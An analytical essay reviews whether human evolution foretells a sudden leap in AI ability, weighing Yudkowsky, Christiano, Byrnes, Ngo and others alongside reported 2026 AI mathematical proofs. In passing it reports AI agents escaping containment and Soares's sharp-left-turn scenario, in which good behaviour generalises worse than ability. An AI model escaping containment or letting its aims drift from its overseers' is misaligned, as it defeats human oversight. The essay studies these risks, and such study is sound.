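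The mathematical results of 2026 fit this forecast only in part. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where smooth flow breaks down, in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it in parallel. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents found their solution after about 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and to verify it. Formal checking therefore came after the discovery, whereas AlphaGeometry's deduction engine helped find its proofs.

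OpenAI's larger October release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, supports the same conclusion. It came with Lean versions of many of the proofs and a promise to add more. A system that reasoned in Lean from the start would have had a formal proof of every result as soon as it finished.

In December, OpenAI published six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, along with a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The conjecture holds that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, explains that the Lean proof uses a different method from the papers. One of the papers relies on Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, while the Lean proof involves counting mathematical objects called non-abelian monopoles. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s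 four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem, which states that a counterexample exists. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

Fang and colleagues were right that formal checking would become important. But these systems seem to find an argument first and formalise it afterwards, which requires a good proof checker but not a new neuro-symbolic architecture. The evidence is incomplete, because the timings do not show whether the agents used Lean or other symbolic tools while searching, or how OpenAI built the internal model.

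### Five eras and an entropy threshold

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* takes its title from a theory in palaeontology, according to which species stay much the same for long periods and change in short bursts. Its three authors are Mark Baciak and Thomas Cellucci, who work at the company Ekta Inc., and Deanna Falkowski of Georgetown University. They divide the history of AI since 1943 into five eras:

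1. Early theory, 1943 to 1956
2. Symbolic AI, 1956 to 1986
3. Statistical methods, 1986 to 2012
4. Deep learning, 2012 to 2017
5. Generative AI, 2017 to the present

They split the last era into four epochs, which begin with the transformer in 2017, the language model GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022, and, in 2024, o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

These boundaries mark very different kinds of events. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski call ChatGPT a "deployment innovation" because its success came from packaging an existing kind of model as a chat service. All four epochs rely on transformers. The long periods of stasis are also hard to find. The fourth era lasted only five years, and their own list for it includes the Go-playing system AlphaGo and two new families of image-generating networks.

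To put the boundaries on a firmer footing, they propose a test based on Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. Each combination of an AI system and a setting in which people use it has a share *p* of total use. The entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all the combinations. H is zero if one combination has all the use, and highest if all have equal shares. A transition occurs when H rises faster than a critical rate:

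dH/dt > λ

Suppose one system has 90% of use and another has 10%, so H is about 0.33. If the shares become equal, H rises to 0.69. If this takes a month, the rate is 0.37 a month, which might count as a transition. If it takes ten years, the rate is 0.003 a month, which probably would not.

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski give λ no value and leave its calibration to future work, yet they state that the launches of ChatGPT and of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, far exceeded the threshold. Without a value for the threshold or a measurement of entropy, this claim rests only on their judgement of two famous events.

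The test can also miss the kind of change it is meant to find. If five designs each have 20% of use and one grows to 96% while the others shrink to 1% each, H falls throughout, from 1.61 to 0.22, so the test records no transition. This matters for the transformer, which *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* describes as an "architectural monoculture" by 2022. H also depends on what people use, not on what AI can do. R1 roughly matched o1 at a much lower reported cost, and a price cut can change market shares without an advance in ability.

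*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* cites one measure of ability, an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. In April 2024, progress at the frontier sped up from about 8 points a year to about 16, but the scores did not jump. The speed-up began five months before o1 was released, in the middle of one of the paper's epochs. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski interpret the early start as a sign of the coming transition, but they could have interpreted a late start as a result of it. They acknowledge that they drew the boundaries between epochs in retrospect and had to use judgement.

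### Taking models apart

Spiro relies on measurements from 935 ablations in 161 papers instead of a list of landmarks. An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a model. Its effect is the relative change in the model's score, so a fall from 80 to 76 is an effect of −4/80, or −5%. The comparison with mutations focuses on the 568 major ablations, which remove a whole component.

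| System | Harmful | Neutral | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, major ablations | 68% | 19% | 13% |
| Bacteriophage φ6 (a virus) | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Yeast | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Fruit fly | 52% | 45% | 3% |

Spiro finds that the effects of changes in AI have a distribution with nearly the same shape as those in the fruit fly, and attributes AI's larger share of beneficial changes to engineers' deliberate search for improvements. But Spiro compares the shapes after rescaling each set of data to the same average and spread. Among the eight organisms, the virus best matches AI in the proportions of harmful, neutral and beneficial changes, and the fruit fly is one of the poorer matches.

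The fruit fly is also one of the six organisms for which Spiro had no measurements of individual mutations. The closest match is therefore between real AI data and a curve that Spiro built from summary statistics, such as the share of harmful mutations. Spiro also says that 0.65, a number describing the shape of the AI data, falls within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but it is slightly above that range.

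The 13% figure is doubtful too. Spiro collected 140 of the experiments by hand and used an AI model, Claude Sonnet, to extract the other 795. None of the 140 showed a benefit. Spiro attributes this to hand collection covering only the removal of components, but the 13% figure also covers only removals. If all 140 belong to the major group, about 17% of the remaining 428 major ablations must have been beneficial. The difference between the two sets might come from the choice of papers, or from errors such as mistaking a higher error rate for a better score.

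Even perfect ablation data could not reveal a jump, because ablations measure how much a finished design depends on its parts, not how the design improved over time. If two laboratories arrived at an identical model, one through fifty small improvements over ten years and the other through a single redesign, removing the same part from each model would have the same effect. The loss from removing a part can also be larger than the gain when engineers first added it, because the other parts have usually adapted to it during training or design.

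### Bursts of new designs

Spiro's evidence for "punctuated" change comes from a catalogue of 125 named architectures, not from the ablations. The architectures appeared from 2012 to 2024, with peaks of 16 in 2017 and 19 in 2021. The yearly counts have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.53. This is lower than the values for both trilobites in the Cambrian (0.79) and mammals after the extinction of the dinosaurs (2.19), although Spiro describes it as falling between them.

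The yearly counts would vary somewhat by chance. If new architectures appeared at random at a constant average rate, the variance of the counts would be about equal to their mean. The mean is 125/13, or 9.6 a year, so the standard deviation would be 3.1 and the coefficient of variation 0.32.

If the average rate had also climbed steadily from 3 designs a year to 16, the trend alone would produce a coefficient of about 0.43, and trend and chance together would produce about 0.54. Steady growth and chance are therefore enough to explain Spiro's figure of 0.53. With such a trend, we would expect only about eight designs in 2017, so the 16 that appeared may reflect a real burst after the transformer, but the coefficient does not establish one. A count of new designs also does not show whether any of them performed much better than its predecessors.

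Spiro's catalogue of repeated inventions is more relevant to a common cause. It lists 14 features, including attention and gating, each of which different groups invented three to five times. If the same problems keep leading to the same solutions, brains and machines might also arrive at similar designs. But AI researchers read work from other fields, so Spiro treats the counts as upper limits.

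### Does the order match?

A common cause is less plausible because AI and brains changed in different orders. Barron and colleagues propose a sequence in which brains gained internal loops (recurrence), whereas language models dropped them. By Spiro's count, the last new recurrent design appeared in 2015, two years before the transformer.

Whether AI architectures appeared in the same order as in animal evolution depends on which part of AI's history is considered. The first artificial neural networks, in the 1950s, were feed-forward, and recurrent ones became common later, so a history that stops before 2017 can match the order in animals. In image recognition, the networks that led the field after 2012 were feed-forward, with no recurrent stage before them.

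Brains and computer hardware have different limits, which helps explain the reversal. A loop lets an insect use fewer neurons, but it can leave a graphics processor partly idle because each calculation depends on the result of the last. A recurrent network has to update its state 1,000 times in succession to process 1,000 tokens, while a 50-layer transformer can process them in 50 successive stages because each layer handles all the tokens together. Pressure to save resources could therefore have shaped both histories but pushed them in opposite directions. Part of Barron and colleagues' explanation for brains would then still hold, but nobody could use the animal sequence to predict the next AI architecture.

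A defender of the parallel could reply that step-by-step reasoning has restored the loop. A model asked to multiply 47 by 36 can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then read both results and add them to get 1,692. The written steps serve as memory and as input to later steps, so the model can carry out a longer calculation than its fixed number of layers would allow in one pass.

This loop is real but narrow. Within a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones, and a result in the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most about 17 bits. By contrast, the loops in an insect's brain connect whole regions through many neurons at once. One advantage of written text is that the model can look back at an exact record instead of relying on activity that fades.

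The reply also weakens the claim that architecture is what matters. Transformers could feed their own output back from the beginning, and developers later learned to make better use of this through prompting and training. If the return of the loop was a transition, it did not require a new architecture. It is also unclear which animal transition it should match. A model that writes a plan and then revises it has something in common with the reflective architecture that Barron and colleagues attribute to humans, but Fang and colleagues compare the same technique with Greek grammar and logic. Because the technique can fit three different places in two sequences, it is weak support for any of them.

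### Other similarities and differences

*Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) compares the two kinds of system more broadly. Some of the similarities it describes exist because engineers copied biology. The artificial neuron, which responds when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, began as a simplified model of a real one, so this similarity is not independent evidence of a common pattern.

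Other similarities are better evidence. Networks trained to recognise objects developed units whose activity correlated with that of neurons in the human visual system, although nobody had programmed those units to do so. Brains and computer chips also follow Rent's rule, which relates the number of connections *C* between a part of a network and the rest to the number of elements *N* in that part:

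C = kNᵖ

Here k is the average number of links per element, and p is about 0.8 in both cases, so doubling the size of a part increases its outside connections by about 74%. Solé and Seoane attribute the match to the need to limit wiring. Shared constraints can therefore produce similar designs, but the similarity doesn't show that either design developed abruptly, since gradual improvement could lead to the same efficient layout.

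The main difference Solé and Seoane find is in autonomy. Natural selection favours organisms that keep themselves alive, while people design most AI systems to perform tasks. They also thought that AI was very far from true language ability, and that feed-forward networks might lack loops essential to intelligence. They published this in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released, and their judgement about language now looks wrong, though the difference in autonomy has held up better.

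*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) defines agency as the degree to which a system's own choices affect its continued existence. A bacterium may starve if it swims away from food, but a chess program can restart after a loss. On the paper's map of natural and artificial minds, AI systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency. Animals had to keep themselves alive at every stage of their evolution, whereas AI reached advanced mathematics without having to do so.

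The map by Solé and colleagues has large empty regions between the clusters, which they attribute to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of what people have designed. A gap between the systems that exist today does not show that any lineage crossed it in a single step, because the intermediate forms may have died out, or engineers may never have built them.

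## The case that human evolution foretells a sudden advance in AI

A gap of this kind separates chimpanzees from humans, and the species in between are extinct. Yudkowsky argues that our ancestors crossed it quickly, with few changes to the brain, and that AI could cross a similar gap just as suddenly. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sets out much of the reasoning, and Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss it again in their written debate (2021).

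### Yudkowsky's argument

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and shares most of its basic design.
2. The two lineages separated about seven million years ago, so natural selection had time for only a limited number of genetic changes.
3. Humans have built nuclear power plants and landed on the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable.
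4. Small changes to a brain can therefore produce enormous gains in what it can do.
5. Small changes to an AI system can do the same.
6. AI researchers could come across such a change before weaker systems have transformed the economy.

Steps 1 to 4 concern brains, and steps 5 and 6 concern AI research. Someone could accept the first four and still doubt that computer programs have a similar threshold.

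Yudkowsky's statements complicate the first step of the argument. In 2013 he wrote that the fourfold difference in brain size explains very little. He reasoned that organs can change size quickly under selection, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner. He concluded that most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms. But in 2021 he said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech". Both can be true if a few genetic changes altered the algorithms in very important ways, but then the argument depends much more on small changes of design than on scale.

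*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives another reason to doubt that scale was enough. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but it produced a much smaller gain in intelligence. Alexander also converts the human timescale of seven million years into AI's. That is 1.4% of the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian, and 1.4% of AI's history since the 1950s is about a year. He rightly calls the comparison forced, since there is no reason that evolution and AI should advance at the same relative rate.

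Yudkowsky adds that intelligence did not become steadily harder to improve. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor using the saved energy elsewhere, and brains would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, people may spend more on lighting when it becomes cheaper. The reasoning supports his claim that the returns had not run out on the way to humans but, as he admits, shows almost nothing about their size.

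An AI could also do something that no hominid could, which is to redesign itself. Yudkowsky borrows a quantity from nuclear physics, *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. If each improvement to an AI enables *k* more of the same size, one initial improvement leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as *k* is below 1. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. A rise from 0.9 to 1.1 would therefore matter far more than a rise from 0.1 to 0.8. But human evolution cannot tell anyone the value of *k* for AI research, because natural selection improved brains from the outside.

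### Why a near miss might achieve little

Christiano expects gradual change because a slightly worse AI should come before an extremely powerful one and have almost as large an effect. He therefore forecasts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI abruptly ends the human economy.

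He accepts that every powerful system has precursors, but argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. No primate other than humans has got 10% of the way to the Moon. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, it was very nearly critical but produced almost no power. The Wright brothers had earlier prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go.

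These cases show that a small technical gap can have large effects. They do not show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose them to make his point. Christiano counters with examples of steady progress in chess programs and ships. Alexander describes both men as drifting into "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one analogy with another. Christiano also replies directly to the chimpanzee case, arguing that evolution was not selecting for technological ability, while AI companies are.

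The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports a better benchmark score, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The AI's IQ has grown at a constant rate, while its effect on the world has jumped.

In 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called a related scenario the "sharp left turn". In this scenario, an AI that has mostly been good at tasks like those in its training begins to do well in many unfamiliar fields at once, much as human intelligence, which evolved for life in small foraging groups, turned out to work for physics. Soares also expects the AI's good behaviour to generalise less well than its abilities, but that is a separate claim. The claim about ability depends on there being a threshold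 of generality, and humans are the only species known to have crossed one.

### Byrnes and the "simple(ish) core of intelligence"

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, makes a more specific version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He starts with the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards the whole cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts with random connections and acquires its skills from experience.

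His next premise is that the genome is too small to contain much detailed knowledge, and a rough calculation supports him. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 billion bits in total. The brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons, so the genome has only one bit for every 17,000 connections. Genes can specify how the brain learns, but most of what an adult knows has to come from learning.

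The third premise is that the brain design that served people on the African savannah has been enough for everything they have done since. People with that design invented farming, science and rockets, and they now number 8 billion. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours, without any further evolution. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers have not yet discovered, and that an AI built around it could learn an unfamiliar job in the same way.

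The genome sets only a loose limit on complexity. Six billion bits is 750 megabytes, and a program that size could be extremely complicated. Even a short algorithm can take a long time to find and get working well. A reply posted under *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, yet the models took many years to develop.

The cortex also explains the human case less well than Byrnes suggests. Chimpanzees and other mammals have a layered cortex too, so its basic learning algorithm cannot by itself explain why only humans built rockets. Byrnes could answer that this supports his view, because it would mean that once the algorithm existed, a few more changes were enough to get from apes to physicists. But then the algorithm had existed for a very long time without producing anything like human achievements.

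Byrnes thinks that language models lack this core because they get most of their ability by imitating text that people wrote. Imitation brings them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge, but he doubts that it can take them far beyond it. His example of going beyond imitation is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy. A language model trained on no grammatical text would not invent a grammar. He compares the AI he has in mind to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, which learned by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate.

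### Byrnes's forecasts

Byrnes uses "new paradigm" to mean a learning algorithm very different from those behind language models. He calls the resulting AI superintelligence once it can figure things out much better and faster than people in practically every field.

| Question | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| When will the new paradigm arrive? | Probably 5 to 25 years after 2025 |
| How much compute will it take to train a human-level AI? | About a thousandth of what language models used in 2022 |
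| How much research will separate the first impressive results from superintelligence? | 0 to 30 person-years |
| How long will that research take? | 0 to 2 years |

The figure for compute implies that a single gaming graphics card could do the training, though Byrnes expects researchers to use several more powerful chips and finish in a couple of weeks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate that ordinary progress halves the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls a thousandfold in less than seven years. But that estimate is for a fixed level of performance, and Byrnes expects the new paradigm to perform far better with less compute.

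The boldest estimate is 0 to 30 person-years. Byrnes contrasts it with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress in language models, which he says assumes millions of person-years of research over the same range of ability. He argues that an AI that does not imitate people has to overcome nearly all the important obstacles before it can do any useful intellectual work. After that, developers could make it larger and faster, or run many copies that share what they learn. For example, it took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player, but very little more for it to surpass everyone.

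The reply posted under his essay disputes the analogy. It estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play, and points out that chess and Go programs took years to pass through the human range. It also argues that researchers would first have a weaker version of the new paradigm, perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and would run it in large data centres or combine it with language models, so progress could be fast without being abrupt. Byrnes says he cannot see what would hold such a system at an intermediate level for long. The reply plausibly answers that making an inefficient algorithm efficient would take time, but nobody can measure how much time for an algorithm that does not exist yet.

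Byrnes does not need self-improvement for any of this. He uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill put into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. Forecasters who expect a rapid advance from language models usually think improving AI will get harder but AI will supply an enormous amount of research effort. Byrnes thinks improving AI will be easy with the right algorithm, so a small team could cause a sudden advance with ordinary effort.

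### Which kind of discontinuity each argument needs

The evidence from human origins mainly supports a change in potential. Yudkowsky points out that brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans could later build a nuclear plant without any new "brainware". Most of the achievements in step 3 came long after the brain that made them possible. To infer a jump in AI, he must also assume that a machine would use its new potential almost immediately. This premise about computers is reasonable, since developers can copy a program in minutes and give it most of what people have written down. The same history also suggests that some of the human advantage came from accumulated culture, which AI can already draw on.

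The argument from self-improvement requires progress to speed up, which could begin gradually as AI takes over more research. The capability half of the sharp left turn requires a jump in the range of things a system can do. Byrnes's forecast also requires a jump, because an advance from unimpressive to superhuman within two years would far exceed the earlier trend. Evidence from the brain supports only his claim that a better learning algorithm exists. His estimates of person-years and elapsed time are judgements about AI research, and someone who agreed with him completely about the cortex could still give estimates a hundred times larger.

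### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes argues that a far better AI paradigm could remain undiscovered even though companies spend billions of dollars looking for better methods. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear many years after they first became possible, but offers some exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These are weak comparisons, because few people were searching hard for any of them. He more hesitantly mentions nuclear chain reactions, which required advances in physics, and suggests that AI may also need an idea that is still missing. He considers the cortex the best evidence, because it is a working learning algorithm that nobody yet understands despite decades of research.

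Another of Byrnes's examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. It was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He used it to argue that people can fail for a long time to find something they badly want, and that a solution can be hard to find without being complicated.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians checked it with several programs the next day.

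Byrnes can no longer use the hypothesis as an example of an unsolved problem, but his first point still holds, because a proof was there to find for 167 years and nobody found it. The new proof doesn't support his second point. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages. The first proof of a theorem is often longer than it needs to be, and mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, though even that would be hard to call simple.

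The proof also gives some support to the critic Byrnes imagined, who said that the hypothesis would have been proved if companies had spent billions on it. Byrnes answered that maybe it would, but not necessarily. Companies did spend billions, though on AI in general, and the hypothesis was proved. Researchers can now use the same AI systems to look for better learning algorithms, so if several more years of that search turn up nothing, the failure will count against Byrnes more heavily than past failures do. The argument from the cortex is unaffected because it never depended on mathematics.

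### Language models in 2026

Most of Byrnes's forecasts concern an AI that nobody has built, so recent results cannot test them. The exception is his forecast that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever further training or tools developers add. For example, he says they will not found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, keeps to this view. In the comments, he writes that people can do a kind of "figuring things out" over long periods that language models cannot, though he finds it tricky to turn this into concrete predictions. He contrasts language models with AlphaZero, which built up its own knowledge of Go and surpassed centuries of human study in days. In his view, language models absorb existing human mathematics and extend it slightly. As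 evidence, he notes that mathematicians could quickly understand an AI result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, using concepts they already had.

Mathematical results from 2026 have made this picture harder to defend. In August, after OpenAI had solved ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers still doubted that language models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) reasoned that if they were, their speed would have led to far more results. Two months later OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, by Williams's count. Gowers's doubt may still be correct, but the reason he gave for it is now much weaker.

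People still contributed a good deal. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also reports that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. The results are therefore consistent with Byrnes's claim that language models cannot run a long project alone. They are much harder to reconcile with his prediction that language models would remain ordinary research aids, like search engines and programming tools.

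The Riemann proof may provide a better test of Byrnes's account of what imitation can achieve. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Byrnes's account will be hard to defend if Alpöge's proof contains such an idea and Claude supplied it, but more plausible if the proof only combines a great many known techniques. Williams reports that the proof is still too long and too rough for anyone to tell.

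Mathematics may also be a special case. Williams suggests that the skill needed for the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. This would fit Byrnes's view. Yudkowsky takes the proof as a warning and compares it to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. The comparison suits his belief in thresholds, since uranium at that level is not ready for a bomb but has already been through most of the enrichment needed for one.

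Events have not matched the older idea of an AI that arrives without warning. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many in his field thought it implausible that a superintelligence would emerge suddenly from a hacker's basement. They expected warning signs first, such as AI agents escaping their containment and solving famous mathematical problems. Aaronson says those signs have now appeared.

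Byrnes expects the new paradigm to look like a minor research topic until shortly before it becomes superhuman, and language models would give no warning of it because they work differently. If he is right, there should be no sign of it in 2026, but that would also be true if no such paradigm were possible. His forecast about language models is easier to refute, because one model that built a large company without human help would be enough.

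## The case that human evolution is a poor guide to AI

Even if humans pulled far ahead of the other apes, their advance is a poor guide to AI if AI development lacks whatever caused it. Critics have proposed two such causes. Christiano thinks that natural selection began to favour the abilities behind science and technology only late in human evolution, whereas AI developers have sought useful abilities all along. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks that culture ended an enormous waste of learning, and that AI development has no comparable waste to end.

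### Christiano's argument about selection

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Chimpanzees evolved under selection for living as chimpanzees, which has little to do with designing technology, doing science or building up knowledge.
2. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better at those things, without natural selection favouring the changes.
3. The traits that selection favours can shift quickly when an animal or its surroundings change. Once human ancestors began to benefit from such abilities, selection could improve them fast.
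4. AI developers select for usefulness throughout.
5. Weaker AI systems should therefore already be useful, and usefulness should rise more smoothly than it did between chimpanzees and humans.

Natural selection could go a long time without favoring culture because it doesn't select for future benefits. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even if their group gains a great deal. Christiano argues more generally that a process gradually improves whatever it selects for but can change other things abruptly. For example, a carmaker that switches to electric motors to save fuel may also make its cars accelerate much faster, even though nobody was working on acceleration.

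Christiano adds that his explanation limits how much we can learn about intelligence from the human case. Before looking at human history, let *q* be the probability that his account of selection is right. If it is right, we would expect a rapid human advance whether or not intelligence has a threshold. The advance therefore had a probability of at least *q* even without a threshold, so observing it can multiply the odds of a threshold by at most 1/*q*. If *q* is one half, someone who began at even odds should end at two to one at most, or 67%.

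In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that this is partly an argument from ignorance. He grants that ability might follow a somewhat different curve when people aim for it directly, but he thinks Christiano has assumed that the curve will be smooth rather than derived it. He argues that whatever natural selection was favouring, it produced humans by adding a modest number of genes, so designs must exist in which a small change brings a large gain in generality.

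*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an early response to Christiano, makes a similar point by imagining a landscape in which height represents ability. Evolution and gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, both move across it in small steps. If ability rose sharply while the steps stayed small, the landscape must have a cliff, and a search that heads straight for greater ability is more likely to reach it. A commenter defends Christiano by suggesting that evolution may have wandered across the landscape until quite recently and only then begun to climb. In that case, a steady slope would look like a cliff to anyone who saw only the bottom and the top.

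Language models so far fit Christiano's prediction that weaker systems would be useful first. ChatGPT was a successful product in 2022, four years before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But language models are only one type of system, and developers might still overlook a very different design.

### Ngo's two questions

Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* credits the argument's usual name to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo (2020) criticised the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, reducing it to two questions, whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. He put the chance of a yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second, but warned that both questions are very hard to define.

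Chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills, but they lack language and are far worse than humans at imitation and teaching. Even parrots, which can form words, have developed nothing like a simple language. Ngo considers three possible reasons other animals lack advanced culture.

| Explanation | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful to animals without near-human abilities in other respects | 40% | Usefulness may rise abruptly even if developers aim for it |
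| Culture would be useful, but selection does not favour it directly | 45% | Christiano's argument is right about evolution |
| Culture is too complex for animals without those other abilities | 15% | AI may gain some skills quickly once it has others |

For the possibility in the top row, Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how faithfully learners copy. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − *p*) individuals before someone gets it wrong, which is 10 individuals when *p* is 90% and 20 when it is 95%. If each generation also invents ten skills, and the next generation copies each known skill with probability *p*, the number of skills that children inherit levels off at 90 when *p* is 90%, 190 when it is 95% and 990 when it is 99%. A steady improvement in copying could therefore greatly increase the number of skills in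 a culture without any sudden change in the brain.

A commenter objects that some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish might become teachable long before building a house does, so each skill could take hold suddenly while the number of teachable skills grew gradually. Ngo accepts that the calculation is only a guide to intuition, but thinks accurate copying matters more when some skills depend on others.

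The middle explanation also has a difficulty. Selection on individuals might well fail to produce language, because language needs a speaker and a listener who trusts the speaker. But altruism faces similar obstacles and has evolved in many animals, often starting among relatives. If a simple culture would have helped chimpanzees so much, it is puzzling that it did not start among relatives too.

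Ngo also doubts that AI developers are immune to oversights. The field dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the networks' limits. The effect of finding an idea late depends on how the idea interacts with compute. If it mainly replaces compute, steady growth in compute smooths out the effect. A late discovery produces a larger jump if the idea multiplies what compute can do, because developers can apply it at once to all the compute they have built up. The transformer seems to have multiplied compute in this way, since its advantage over the older LSTM networks grew with scale.

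Developers may also fail to select for what they want. They choose the goal of training, but the training process determines the details of the network, and nobody fully understands the result. They may train a model on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader skills follow, as happened with the language model GPT-3. In that case, Ngo argues, the developers' intentions would do little to prevent jumps.

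### Answers to Ngo

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies in the comments that Ngo has compared how well evolution and people optimise, when the important difference is what they select for. Even if people optimised no better than evolution, Shah would expect smooth progress as long as they kept judging AI by its usefulness. He gives the example of a physicist who, because of earlier training, quickly learns abstract algebra to study general relativity. A graph would show a jump in the physicist's skill in algebra but not in physics.

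Ngo answers that culture did eventually improve human fitness, so one can equally say that evolution was selecting for fitness, but badly. He proposes a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys over many generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking the monkeys' progress would be about as abrupt as ours, while Shah thinks it would be much more continuous.

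Another commenter calculated from Ngo's two figures that, if the answers are independent, there is only a 15% chance that both are yes, so Christiano's argument should have an 85% chance of failing. Yet Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast advance. He explained that he was answering a rebuttal of one piece of support for the original claim, so even a decisive answer would leave most of the question open. The commenters also disagreed about whether a yes to the question about chimpanzees favours Christiano or Yudkowsky, which suggests that the two percentages are not very useful.

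Shah's reply is convincing for ideas that developers are already testing, since a company will notice if a modified model is more useful. It does not apply to ideas that nobody is trying. Byrnes's forecast depends on there being such an idea, a neglected learning algorithm, and Christiano's argument cannot rule that out.

### Pope's argument about lost learning

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and natural selection only slightly changes the mix of genes in the next generation. Humans, however, pass on some of their knowledge through culture. Because brains learn much faster than genes change, preserving even a small part of what they learn can greatly speed up progress.

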